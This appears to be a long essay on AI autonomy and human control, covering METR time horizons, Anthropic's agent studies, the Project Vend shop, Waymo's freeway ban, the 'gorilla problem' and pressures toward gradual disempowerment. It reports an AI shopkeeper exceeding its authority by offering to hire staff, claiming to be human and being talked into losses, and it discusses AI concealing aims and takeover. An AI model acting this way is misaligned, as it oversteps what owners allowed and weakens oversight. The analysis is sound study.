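| Sets sub-goals and obtains resources | The system decides that it needs a second depot, borrows money and rents one | The overall goal and the physical upkeep |
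| Maintains and reproduces its equipment | Machines repair the lorries, build new ones, and make the chips and electricity that they use | The overall goal |
| Chooses its final ends | The system gives up parcels for some purpose of its own | Nothing |

A *sub-goal* is worth achieving only because it helps with something else, as the depot helps with parcels. A *final end* is something the system pursues for its own sake.

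A machine doesn't have to acquire these abilities in order. Bacteria maintain and reproduce themselves without planning, and a chess program plans very well but can't repair its own power supply.

Machines have run fixed programs since the Jacquard loom, and some run unattended for years. How long a machine runs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have lost. A lamp on a timer may go untouched all winter, but a person decided everything it does in advance.

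### Choosing a plan

The best-known measure of how well AI plans and carries out work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write a curve of this kind is

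*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* (beta) sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of 40 hours and a *β* of 1 would succeed at about 91% of four-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks. If a project consisted of ten four-hour tasks in a row, and any uncorrected failure ruined it, the model would have about a 39% chance of finishing. A model with a horizon of a working week would therefore still need somebody to catch its mistakes over a month of work.

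The time horizon measures a task's difficulty, and METR warns that it isn't how long an agent can run alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times used to measure difficulty come from professionals who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

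By early 2026, the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

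The growth rate is better established than the number of hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

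A more damaging objection is that work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies.

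Naam's figures are compatible with METR's test results, because METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR reports that agents do worse on messy tasks and when a person judges the work as a whole. AI can choose and carry out long plans when somebody has specified the task well. But specifying the task is often a large part of the job, and the company data suggest that AI can realistically handle only much shorter assignments when nobody has done it.

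### How much autonomy people grant

What an agent can do alone also differs from what people let it do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examines the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

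People have been giving AI agents more autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that users let the agent act without asking permission for each step in about 20% of sessions, and did so more often as they gained experience. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level five, where the computer needs approval, to about level seven, where it acts and then reports. Over three months, the length that only one in a thousand uninterrupted runs exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

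The forty-five minutes and the working week measure different things. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic explains that METR's figure, the working week, is the time a task would take a person, in a test where nobody interrupts and mistakes have no consequences. The forty-five minutes come from actual use, where Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

Interventions may have fallen because the agent needed less correction or because its users checked it less carefully. Success rates rose at the same time, so better performance probably explains a good part of the fall. But Anthropic sells the product and its staff know the agent unusually well, so other companies might not get the same results. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

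### An AI that kept a shop

When a programmer asks an AI for a working program, the programmer has already chosen the project. Whoever runs a business has to keep making new decisions, such as which goods to stock or whether to hire somebody. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an AI could run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff named Claudius, ran the shop for about a month with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company.

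Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, research prices with a web browser and take payment before placing an order. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which raised prices and lengthened waits but made its promises more realistic. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

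Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled store credits. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The business made money, but Anthropic suspects that Cash was more of a hindrance than a help.

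Several failures happened when Claudius or Cash took a new step that seemed helpful:

- An engineer proposed fixing a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security officer. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and had no authority to hire anyone.
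- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

In these episodes, Claudius set sub-goals readily but didn't reliably identify which ones it had the right to pursue. It could obtain little alone, because Anthropic never connected it to a payment system and so a person checked every purchase.

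Agents had more freedom to trade in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's employees, who could not approve or reject a deal once trading had started. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and exchanged the actual goods according to one of them. The market was small and friendly, but it shows that Anthropic had chosen to require human approval of purchases in the shop, and that an owner can remove this safeguard.

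Claudius ran on models from 2025, and models from late 2026 would probably avoid many of its mistakes. Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the job, called Vending-Bench, but Anthropic doubts that simulations can anticipate the variety of situations that come up in a real shop.

METR's November update gives more recent evidence on whether models can choose worthwhile projects. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test involves judging what is worth finding out, and setting a good sub-goal depends largely on the same judgment. However, the test-design result covers only one kind of project, and METR's staff have high standards.

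### Chips, power and repair

Even if Claudius had made no mistakes, it would have run out of stock within days without people to fill the fridge. Employees of Andon Labs and Anthropic delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. When Claudius's merchandise agent needed engraved cubes, Andon Labs bought the laser machine that engraved them.

AI software is much closer to reproducing itself than the hardware it runs on is, because the software is easy to copy and helps to write its successors. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But every copy runs on chips. Making chips takes specialised machines, very pure chemicals and steady electricity, and each of these depends on other factories, mines and repair crews.

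Maintaining existing equipment is easier than reproducing it. Suppose a data centre has robots that can swap a broken chip for a spare but cannot make new chips. If a tenth of the working chips fail each year, about 35% will still work ten years after the spares run out. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because power stations need fuel and parts too.

A nearly self-sufficient system can still depend heavily on people. Machines might make 99% of a driverless lorry's 10,000 parts without human help, while people make the other 100. If the lorry can't run without one of those 100 parts, whoever makes that part can stop the fleet by withholding it once existing stock runs out. This is the same bottleneck that Growiec and colleagues describe for thinking, applied to physical work.

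No system in these trials is close to maintaining and reproducing its own equipment. This protects people against an AI that tries to manage without them, because it would destroy its own supply of power and parts.

The need for human labour gives less protection against an AI that can pay people. Claudius's answer to shoplifting was to hire a guard, and a more competent system with a bank account could hire electricians and engineers without building a single robot. People would still do the physical work, but a machine would direct them. One electrician's refusal would make little difference if another accepted the job. The need for human labour limits what AI can do only if enough people are willing to refuse the work and know whom they are working for.

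### Whose ends?

Choosing one's final ends is the ability closest to Margaryan's idea of agency, since it involves examining one's purposes and perhaps rejecting them. The trials provide no clear case of it. The shop's owners told Claudius to run a business, and it never chose a different purpose.

However, it pursued the goal in a way they hadn't intended. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Nobody at Anthropic asked for a shopkeeper that would put being agreeable ahead of making a profit, and Claudius didn't choose to be one.

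A system can therefore have aims that its owners did not give it and that it did not choose. People are similar, since many of their deepest desires come from evolution and upbringing. No human being has chosen their own aims if that means choosing them without any prior desires.

Whether people can notice and correct a machine's unwanted aim matters more for human control than where the aim came from. This considerably weakens Margaryan's reply, because a system that plans well, obtains resources and pursues a slightly wrong aim could take important decisions away from people even if it never reflects on its purposes. It also weakens Harari's image of a murderous knife, which suggests a machine that forms its own intentions. The more ordinary danger is a machine that carries out its instructions, or the version of them it learned in training.

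### Waymo's cars in November 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis are perhaps the most familiar machines that work without a human operator. By November 2026 the company was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). A passenger gives the destination, and the car chooses the route, the lane and when to brake.

Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

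The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

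On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, even though they drove more safely than people. It declared the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety." On November 5, three of the cars had entered a section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

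The department did this by changing Waymo's permit, and its order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo itself then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept driving themselves on city streets.

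A Waymo car chooses its driving plan and little else. It doesn't raise money, make its own parts or decide which cities to serve. Remote staff can help when a car runs into trouble, which is one reason Reimer says that "it is not autonomous driving". He calls it highly automated, with many people behind the scenes.

The case is good evidence that people can keep control of machines that no person is steering. The regulator judged the cars by what they did on the road, so it didn't need to understand the driving software. It left Waymo to prove that the cars could handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

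California has shown that it can stop Waymo's cars, but that is only part of oversight, and correcting them has been harder. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July, but by November its cars were driving into construction zones again.

The regulator could impose the freeway ban partly because Waymo needs a permit and other drivers can see its cars' mistakes. The ban also disrupted passengers little, since they could take a slower Waymo through the city streets or get on the freeway with a human driver. If most people in Los Angeles had given up their cars and never learned to drive, the same order would leave many of them unable to get to work, and the regulator might well wait for a more serious incident than a car in a construction zone before issuing it.

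## Is intelligence what keeps humans in control?

California's officials didn't need to drive better than Waymo's driverless cars to bar them from the state's freeways in November 2026. A well-known argument about AI implies that control of this kind won't last once machines are clever enough. It begins with the position of humans among the animals:

1. Humans control other animals because humans are more intelligent.
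2. In general, the more intelligent party tends to control the less intelligent one.
3. AI may become more intelligent than people.
4. So people may lose control to AI.

The argument is usually called the "gorilla problem", a name that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Campanella's *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024), the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to the line that led to humans around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world.

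In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He reasons that if intelligence gave humans power over other species, then building something more intelligent leaves us trying to keep power permanently over something more powerful than we are. The mathematician Alan Turing drew the same conclusion in a 1951 lecture, telling the audience to expect machines "to take control" at some stage.

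According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans would similarly come to depend on a superintelligent machine. Bostrom adds that we have the advantage of making the first move. Gorillas lacked this advantage because they didn't design humans and couldn't test an early version of them.

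Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Fortune (2025) reports that in August 2025 he said the only model we have of such control is "a mother being controlled by her baby", and urged developers to give AI something like maternal instincts.

The baby in Hinton's proposal is a strange model of control, because it can get milk by crying but doesn't decide where the family lives or who its doctor is. It has no cognitive control, since its mother does the planning and deciding. If the proposal worked perfectly, people might be safe and well looked after while AI made every important decision.

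### Chimpanzees and jumbo jets

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, offers one objection to the argument: intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can be smarter than humans overall. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

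Russell doesn't believe in a single scale of intelligence either. A search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program, so he expects no single moment when AI overtakes people. The argument requires only that AI surpass people in the abilities that matter for getting and keeping control.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that machines could surpass human intelligence even if intelligence is hard to define. It borrows a joke from a paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human, on the grounds that size is hard to define. A snake might be 40 feet long and six inches wide, and it is unclear how to weigh a hot-air balloon, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

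That refutes the claim that the comparison is meaningless. It doesn't show how much the difference matters, since a jumbo jet's pilot is much smaller than the jet and still flies it. But the third premise is only that AI *may* become more intelligent than people, and that is hard to rule out after the puzzle games and mathematical proofs of 2026. The problems are in the first two premises.

### Brains, recipes and numbers

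Our species is about 300,000 years old. For nearly all of that time, people lived in small bands, big cats sometimes ate them, and they had little influence over what happened to gorillas. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and useful steam engines appeared about 300 years ago. As far as anyone can tell, human brains have not grown since farming began, so bigger brains can't explain why people today have so much more power over other animals than their ancestors did.

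The stock of knowledge that people inherit did grow, and so did the number of people who can work together. Transpolitica lists three ways humans avoid being overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers: technology such as spears and tranquiliser guns, strength of numbers, and cunning, which is the only one of the three that belongs to an individual brain.

Intelligence may not even keep a person alive without knowledge inherited from others. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for a very long time. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but despite their intelligence they probably didn't know how to prepare it safely.

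Human control over other species is also less complete than the argument implies. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy researchers, observed in 2023 that viruses, cockroaches and rats compete very successfully with people without being especially intelligent. Rats, for example, still live in most cities despite efforts to get rid of them.

Still, chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and didn't develop farming or engines. Human brains seem to have made the accumulation of knowledge possible because they are good at learning from other people. Bostrom would accept much of this. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, he attributes language, technology and complex social organisation to a modest advantage in intelligence, with each generation building on the last. So the first premise should instead be that humans dominate because they can accumulate knowledge and cooperate,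 which required a certain kind of brain.

AI could share a good part of this advantage. Developers train it on a large portion of what people have written down, so it gains much of that stock of knowledge at once. Russell expects every copy of a truly general AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills, which would remove the need for large numbers of specialists and the hierarchies that organise them. If a delivery firm ran 1,000 copies of a dispatching program and one copy worked out how to reach a certain street during a flood, the firm could give the method to the other 999 overnight, while human dispatchers would each have to learn it separately.

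Other parts of the inheritance are harder for AI to copy, such as knowledge that was never written down. A lot of human cooperation also depends on property, contracts and trust. A bank lends to a stranger, for example, because a court will enforce the loan. An AI system has no standing of its own in these arrangements, so it has to act through people or companies that do. Unlike humans, who never needed gorillas' permission for anything, AI still needs people's permission for most of what it does outside a computer.

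The objection from culture implies that raw intelligence wouldn't be enough for AI to take humanity's place, since AI would also need access to what humans have built. But it also implies that AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than the cleverest person. A very large number of moderately clever copies that pool what they learn might be enough.

### Experts who take instructions

Most of an airline's shareholders couldn't run it, but together they can remove the managers who do. Voters can also remove a government whose officials drafted the national budget, though few of them could draft one themselves. Economists call the party who delegates a *principal* and the party who acts for them an *agent*. Principals routinely direct agents who have more expertise than they do, so the second premise is false if it means that the more intelligent party always ends up in control.

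AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes a hopeful case that people could steer AI of superintelligent ability the way they already run very large projects, through authority, delegation, accountability and review. These methods work without controlling anybody's private thoughts. For example, a city might have one AI system draft a transport plan, have several others check it for faults, and release the money in stages as each part is shown to work.

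Whether this would work depends on why it works with people. A simple calculation helps. Suppose that an agent would gain *G* by cheating, that the principal would catch it with probability *p*, and that being caught would cost the agent *L*. An agent who cares only about its own gains and losses stays honest if

*pL* > *G*.

Suppose a manager could make $1 million by hiding losses but would forfeit $10 million if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $2 million, so hiding the losses isn't profitable. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected cost is $500,000 and hiding them becomes profitable, even though the manager and the shareholders are as intelligent as before.

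Shareholders may not understand a company's accounts, but they can raise *p* by hiring rival experts to audit them. If two auditors each catch 70% of frauds independently, only 9% get past both, compared with 30% if the second auditor thinks exactly as the first does. Several competing companies make leading AI models, but they train them by similar methods on similar text, so the models may well miss the same things. Using two copies of one model, as Anthropic did for its AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive, is close to using the same auditor twice. People could keep this safeguard for AI, but they would have to make some effort to use systems that differ.

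Being able to judge the result without following the reasoning also helps a principal keep control. A customer can see whether a parcel arrived, and a regulator can count crashes. Checking can work even when the checker is far less capable, since a fairly simple program can verify a mathematical proof that no human could have found. It works badly for a pension policy whose effects take 30 years to appear, whether a person or an AI designed it. For any task, an AI's results should be about as easy to check as a person's. But if people use AI mainly for what they can't do themselves, the share of decisions that nobody can check will probably rise.

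Legal force raises *L*. A court can fine or imprison a dishonest manager, but these threats would have little effect on a program that owns nothing and has no body. The court can still punish the company that runs the program and order the company to turn it off. Because the law acts on AI through its owners, it protects people only as long as those owners are able to obey.

Another condition is mutual dependence. The manager needs a salary and the company needs a manager, so each has a reason not to push the other too far. People have similar leverage over AI while it needs them for electricity, chips and repairs, but they also depend on AI. A company that has closed its planning department can't easily switch off the software that replaced it. This condition seems the most likely of the four to weaken, because every task a firm hands over makes the software harder to switch off.

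None of these safeguards was designed for agents who all oppose their principal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of the CIA, which no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, because no security procedure is good enough to make loyalty irrelevant. Most managers and officials have consciences and friends, and many have little wish to cheat, so their *G* in the formula is often close to zero even before any checks.

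Anthropic's shopkeeper had an unintended tendency to please customers at the shop's expense, and a more capable system with an unintended aim could benefit from concealing it. So *G* may not be zero for AI, though the Internet Governance Project would set it at zero there as well, on the grounds that a machine has no motives of its own. Making *G* small for AI is a large part of what researchers mean by alignment, and the principal–agent comparison doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary.

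### States and corporations

A large company can design and build an airliner, and a state can wage a war, neither of which an individual could do alone. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025) uses such institutions as a counterexample to Hinton. Their abilities far exceed any one person's, yet people have mostly, if imperfectly, steered them towards human benefit.

One reassuring view is that humanity has lived with superhuman agents for centuries and AI would be another. The Internet Governance Project holds a similar view. It describes markets, laws and bureaucracies as "externalized" intelligence, a kind of human control that no single person exercises directly, and regards AI as a recent example. In its view, people who dislike the overall results can change the rules through public policy.

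But Bowkis also notes that, to control these bodies, people have relied on getting a similarly powerful body to act, as when one state imposes sanctions on another or the European Union passes laws against social media companies. The East India Company was a trading firm that came to rule much of India, and the people it ruled could not simply vote it out. Its rule ended in 1858, when the British state took over.

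If AI became more capable than any state or company, only other AI could match its power. Bowkis suggests using AI to check AI through a method called debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge and each has an incentive to expose the other's lies. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to get away with. Bowkis concedes that people may not be able to judge a debate between two sufficiently powerful systems.

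States and companies also consist of people, any of whom can refuse, resign or call a journalist. A state or company is far more intelligent than any of its members, but it can't act without them. An AI system that did a company's planning would not depend on people in this way. The record of states and corporations is therefore decent evidence that people can control something more capable than an individual when it is made up of individuals, but much weaker evidence that they can control other things more capable than an individual.

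### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the whole argument is based on the wrong measure. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too.

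Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). They argue that we should study power. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they complain that people who worry about catastrophe often conflate the two. Narayanan explained on a podcast that power belongs jointly to a system and its environment, and that the environment is "something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025)).

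Two delivery firms could install the same routing model. One might let it read a map and suggest routes, while the other might give it control of the bank account, the keys to the depot and the right to hire. The model would be equally capable in both firms but have far more power in the second. Anthropic made the same kind of choice when it let its trading agents, but not its shopkeeper, spend without a person's approval.

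A model doesn't gain more access just by becoming more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, and should be, so that AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They recommend auditing systems before use, monitoring them afterwards, and giving each one only the access its job requires. They think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so isn't particularly hard.

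They also argue that human ability comes largely from mastering tools and isn't fixed by biology. AI is one of those tools, so progress in AI can make humans more capable too. They predict, for instance, that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it fits human history fairly well. Burke and Wills had plenty of capability but died because they lacked power over their surroundings. The strongest reply is consistent with this distinction. It is that the outside limits on an AI system are mostly people's decisions, such as a manager granting access, a regulator issuing a permit or a board approving a budget, and a sufficiently useful or persuasive system can affect those decisions. The AI Futures Project expects that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to influence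 bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters, rather than the most careful, will set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without hospital approval.

The doctors' use of AI is better evidence of informal adoption than of lost control. Some type in a treatment plan, ask the AI to check it for problems, and then decide for themselves. Writers who expect AI to displace institutions also tend to be vague about how this would happen. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), mock them for treating AI as a universal solvent.

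A less dramatic case is enough for the reply. Suppose the board of the second delivery firm asks its AI whether the routing model should also control payments, and usually takes the advice. The limit on the model's access is still outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, but an AI now helps decide where the limit goes. The phrase "something that we control" describes the environment today, and it can't settle the dispute, which is about whether that will stay true.

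dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a May 2025 debate in which Kapoor argued that people will increasingly work at supervising AI and will have a lasting role in monitoring and verifying what it does. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, thought this role would be brief because AI would soon be better at monitoring AI. Even if Lifland is right about that, humans could stay in control, since an owner can keep human monitors who are worse at the job. Doing so would cost money, though, and a competitor might not do it.

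Even a large gain in AI's power would not necessarily disempower people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales points out that writers on takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, have mostly argued that AI could become very powerful and have said much less about why this would disempower people. An AI that runs a power station better gives the station's owners more electricity. They lose control only if they can no longer change what the station does.

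### A weaker premise

The claim that the more intelligent party tends to control the less intelligent one is too strong. It rests mainly on the example of humans and other animals, where only humans had writing, weapons and organised cooperation. It does not fit well with how shareholders, voters and patients direct people who know more than they do.

The remaining premise is that people can direct something more intelligent than they are only while somebody can check its work and they can still stop it without losing more than they are willing to lose. Greater intelligence tends to make the work harder to check and the losses from stopping it larger. If AI becomes more intelligent than people, they may lose control of it by letting those conditions lapse, without the AI having to outwit anyone. A firm might drop its second auditor to save money, or close the planning office that could have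 taken over when the software failed.

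## Why would people hand planning and decisions to AI?

People can lose control of a machine that is no cleverer than they are if it works faster than they can follow. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). Many people then assumed that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, and that people could therefore change its course at any time. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but the machine might finish its task long before they understood it, so their criticism would come too late.

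Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 40 metres before touching the brake. The brake works and the driver has every right to use it, but the car may already have hit the wall. Wiener gave no formula, but the condition for preventing harm is roughly

*n* + *d* + *a* < *h*,

where *n* is the time a person needs to notice the problem, *d* the time to decide what to do, *a* the time for the action to take effect, and *h* the time the machine takes to do the harm.

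A faster machine shortens *h*, but a person can also be too late because *n* is long. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Even with an off switch, its owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener likened this to ataxia, in which patients have working muscles but can't stand because they can't sense their body's position.

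By 1960, programs that learned checkers from past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. These defeats were harmless, but Wiener concluded that before we start a machine we can't interrupt in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want.

This explains how the owner of a fast machine might lose control of it, but not why anyone would buy one and let it make decisions.

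### Four pressures

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes four pressures that could lead firms to hand decisions to AI even if no firm wants to lose control and no AI tries to take it. The most familiar is competition. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments or supplies, a firm that checks every one will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, and will lose business to them unless it delegates too.

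The AI companies themselves are a real example. Anthropic has argued that the world should keep the option of pausing development of the most advanced AI, but it would not commit to stopping alone. According to The State of AI, it reasoned that if only one company stopped, this would change who leads and achieve little else. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Many people consider Anthropic's reasoning self-serving, and it does suit the company, but it could also be sincere. Any of its competitors could give the same reason.

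The second pressure is that AI is easy to copy. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can run another copy of a program for the cost of the computing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as a share of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The copies of Claude closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

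The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the result doesn't show that each agent was a better researcher. But it shows how easily a company can buy extra hours of work from agents, when hiring 20 qualified people for a single week would be much harder. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Running many copies is also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

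The third reason is that AI faces lighter rules than workers do. Employers have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security contributions for their workers, and few similar rules apply to software. American truck drivers, for example, may drive for at most 11 hours before they must take 10 hours off. A trip of 1,000 miles at 60 miles an hour takes about 17 hours, so a driver working alone has to stop overnight, while a driverless truck can keep going. American employers also pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, but no comparable tax on a program that does the same work.

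The limit on driving hours exists because tired people crash, so it would make little sense to apply it to software. But a rule that raises only the cost of human drivers gives firms a reason to replace them, even if the rule is sensible. Some rules do apply to AI. Waymo needs a permit to run its cars in California, and the EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI, so Kulveit and colleagues overstate the case when they write that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum". Such rules can slow delegation or put conditions on it, but they don't remove the difference in tax.

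Kulveit and colleagues call the last pressure "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a task, students have less reason to spend years learning it, and employers have less reason to teach it. Fewer people can then do the task, so AI becomes more necessary, even if it performs worse than expected. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Hospitals kept training them and still need them a decade later. If they had stopped, they might now depend on software only because nobody was left to read the scans.

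The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation was reliable, then brought the training back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The navy could reverse its decision easily because some people still knew how to use a sextant and the course was short. Reviving a profession that takes ten years to learn would be harder.

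Expertise still has value for people who work with AI, which weakens this fourth pressure for now. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 programming sessions with Claude Code, Claude did more work for each instruction when the person knew more about the subject. Students who expect expertise to remain valuable have a good reason to keep studying. But one Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months, and people's skills can fade while they still have the job.

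### A million decisions a day

The cost of checking shows how the first two pressures work together. Suppose a firm's AI agents make a million decisions a day. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each decision can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 6,250 reviewers. If each reviewer costs $240 a day, each check would cost $1.50.

| Reviewers | Share of decisions checked | Cost per day | Cost spread over all decisions |
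|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 100% | $1,500,000 | $1.50 each |
| 50 | 0.8% | $12,000 | 1.2 cents each |
| 10 | 0.16% | $2,400 | 0.24 cents each |

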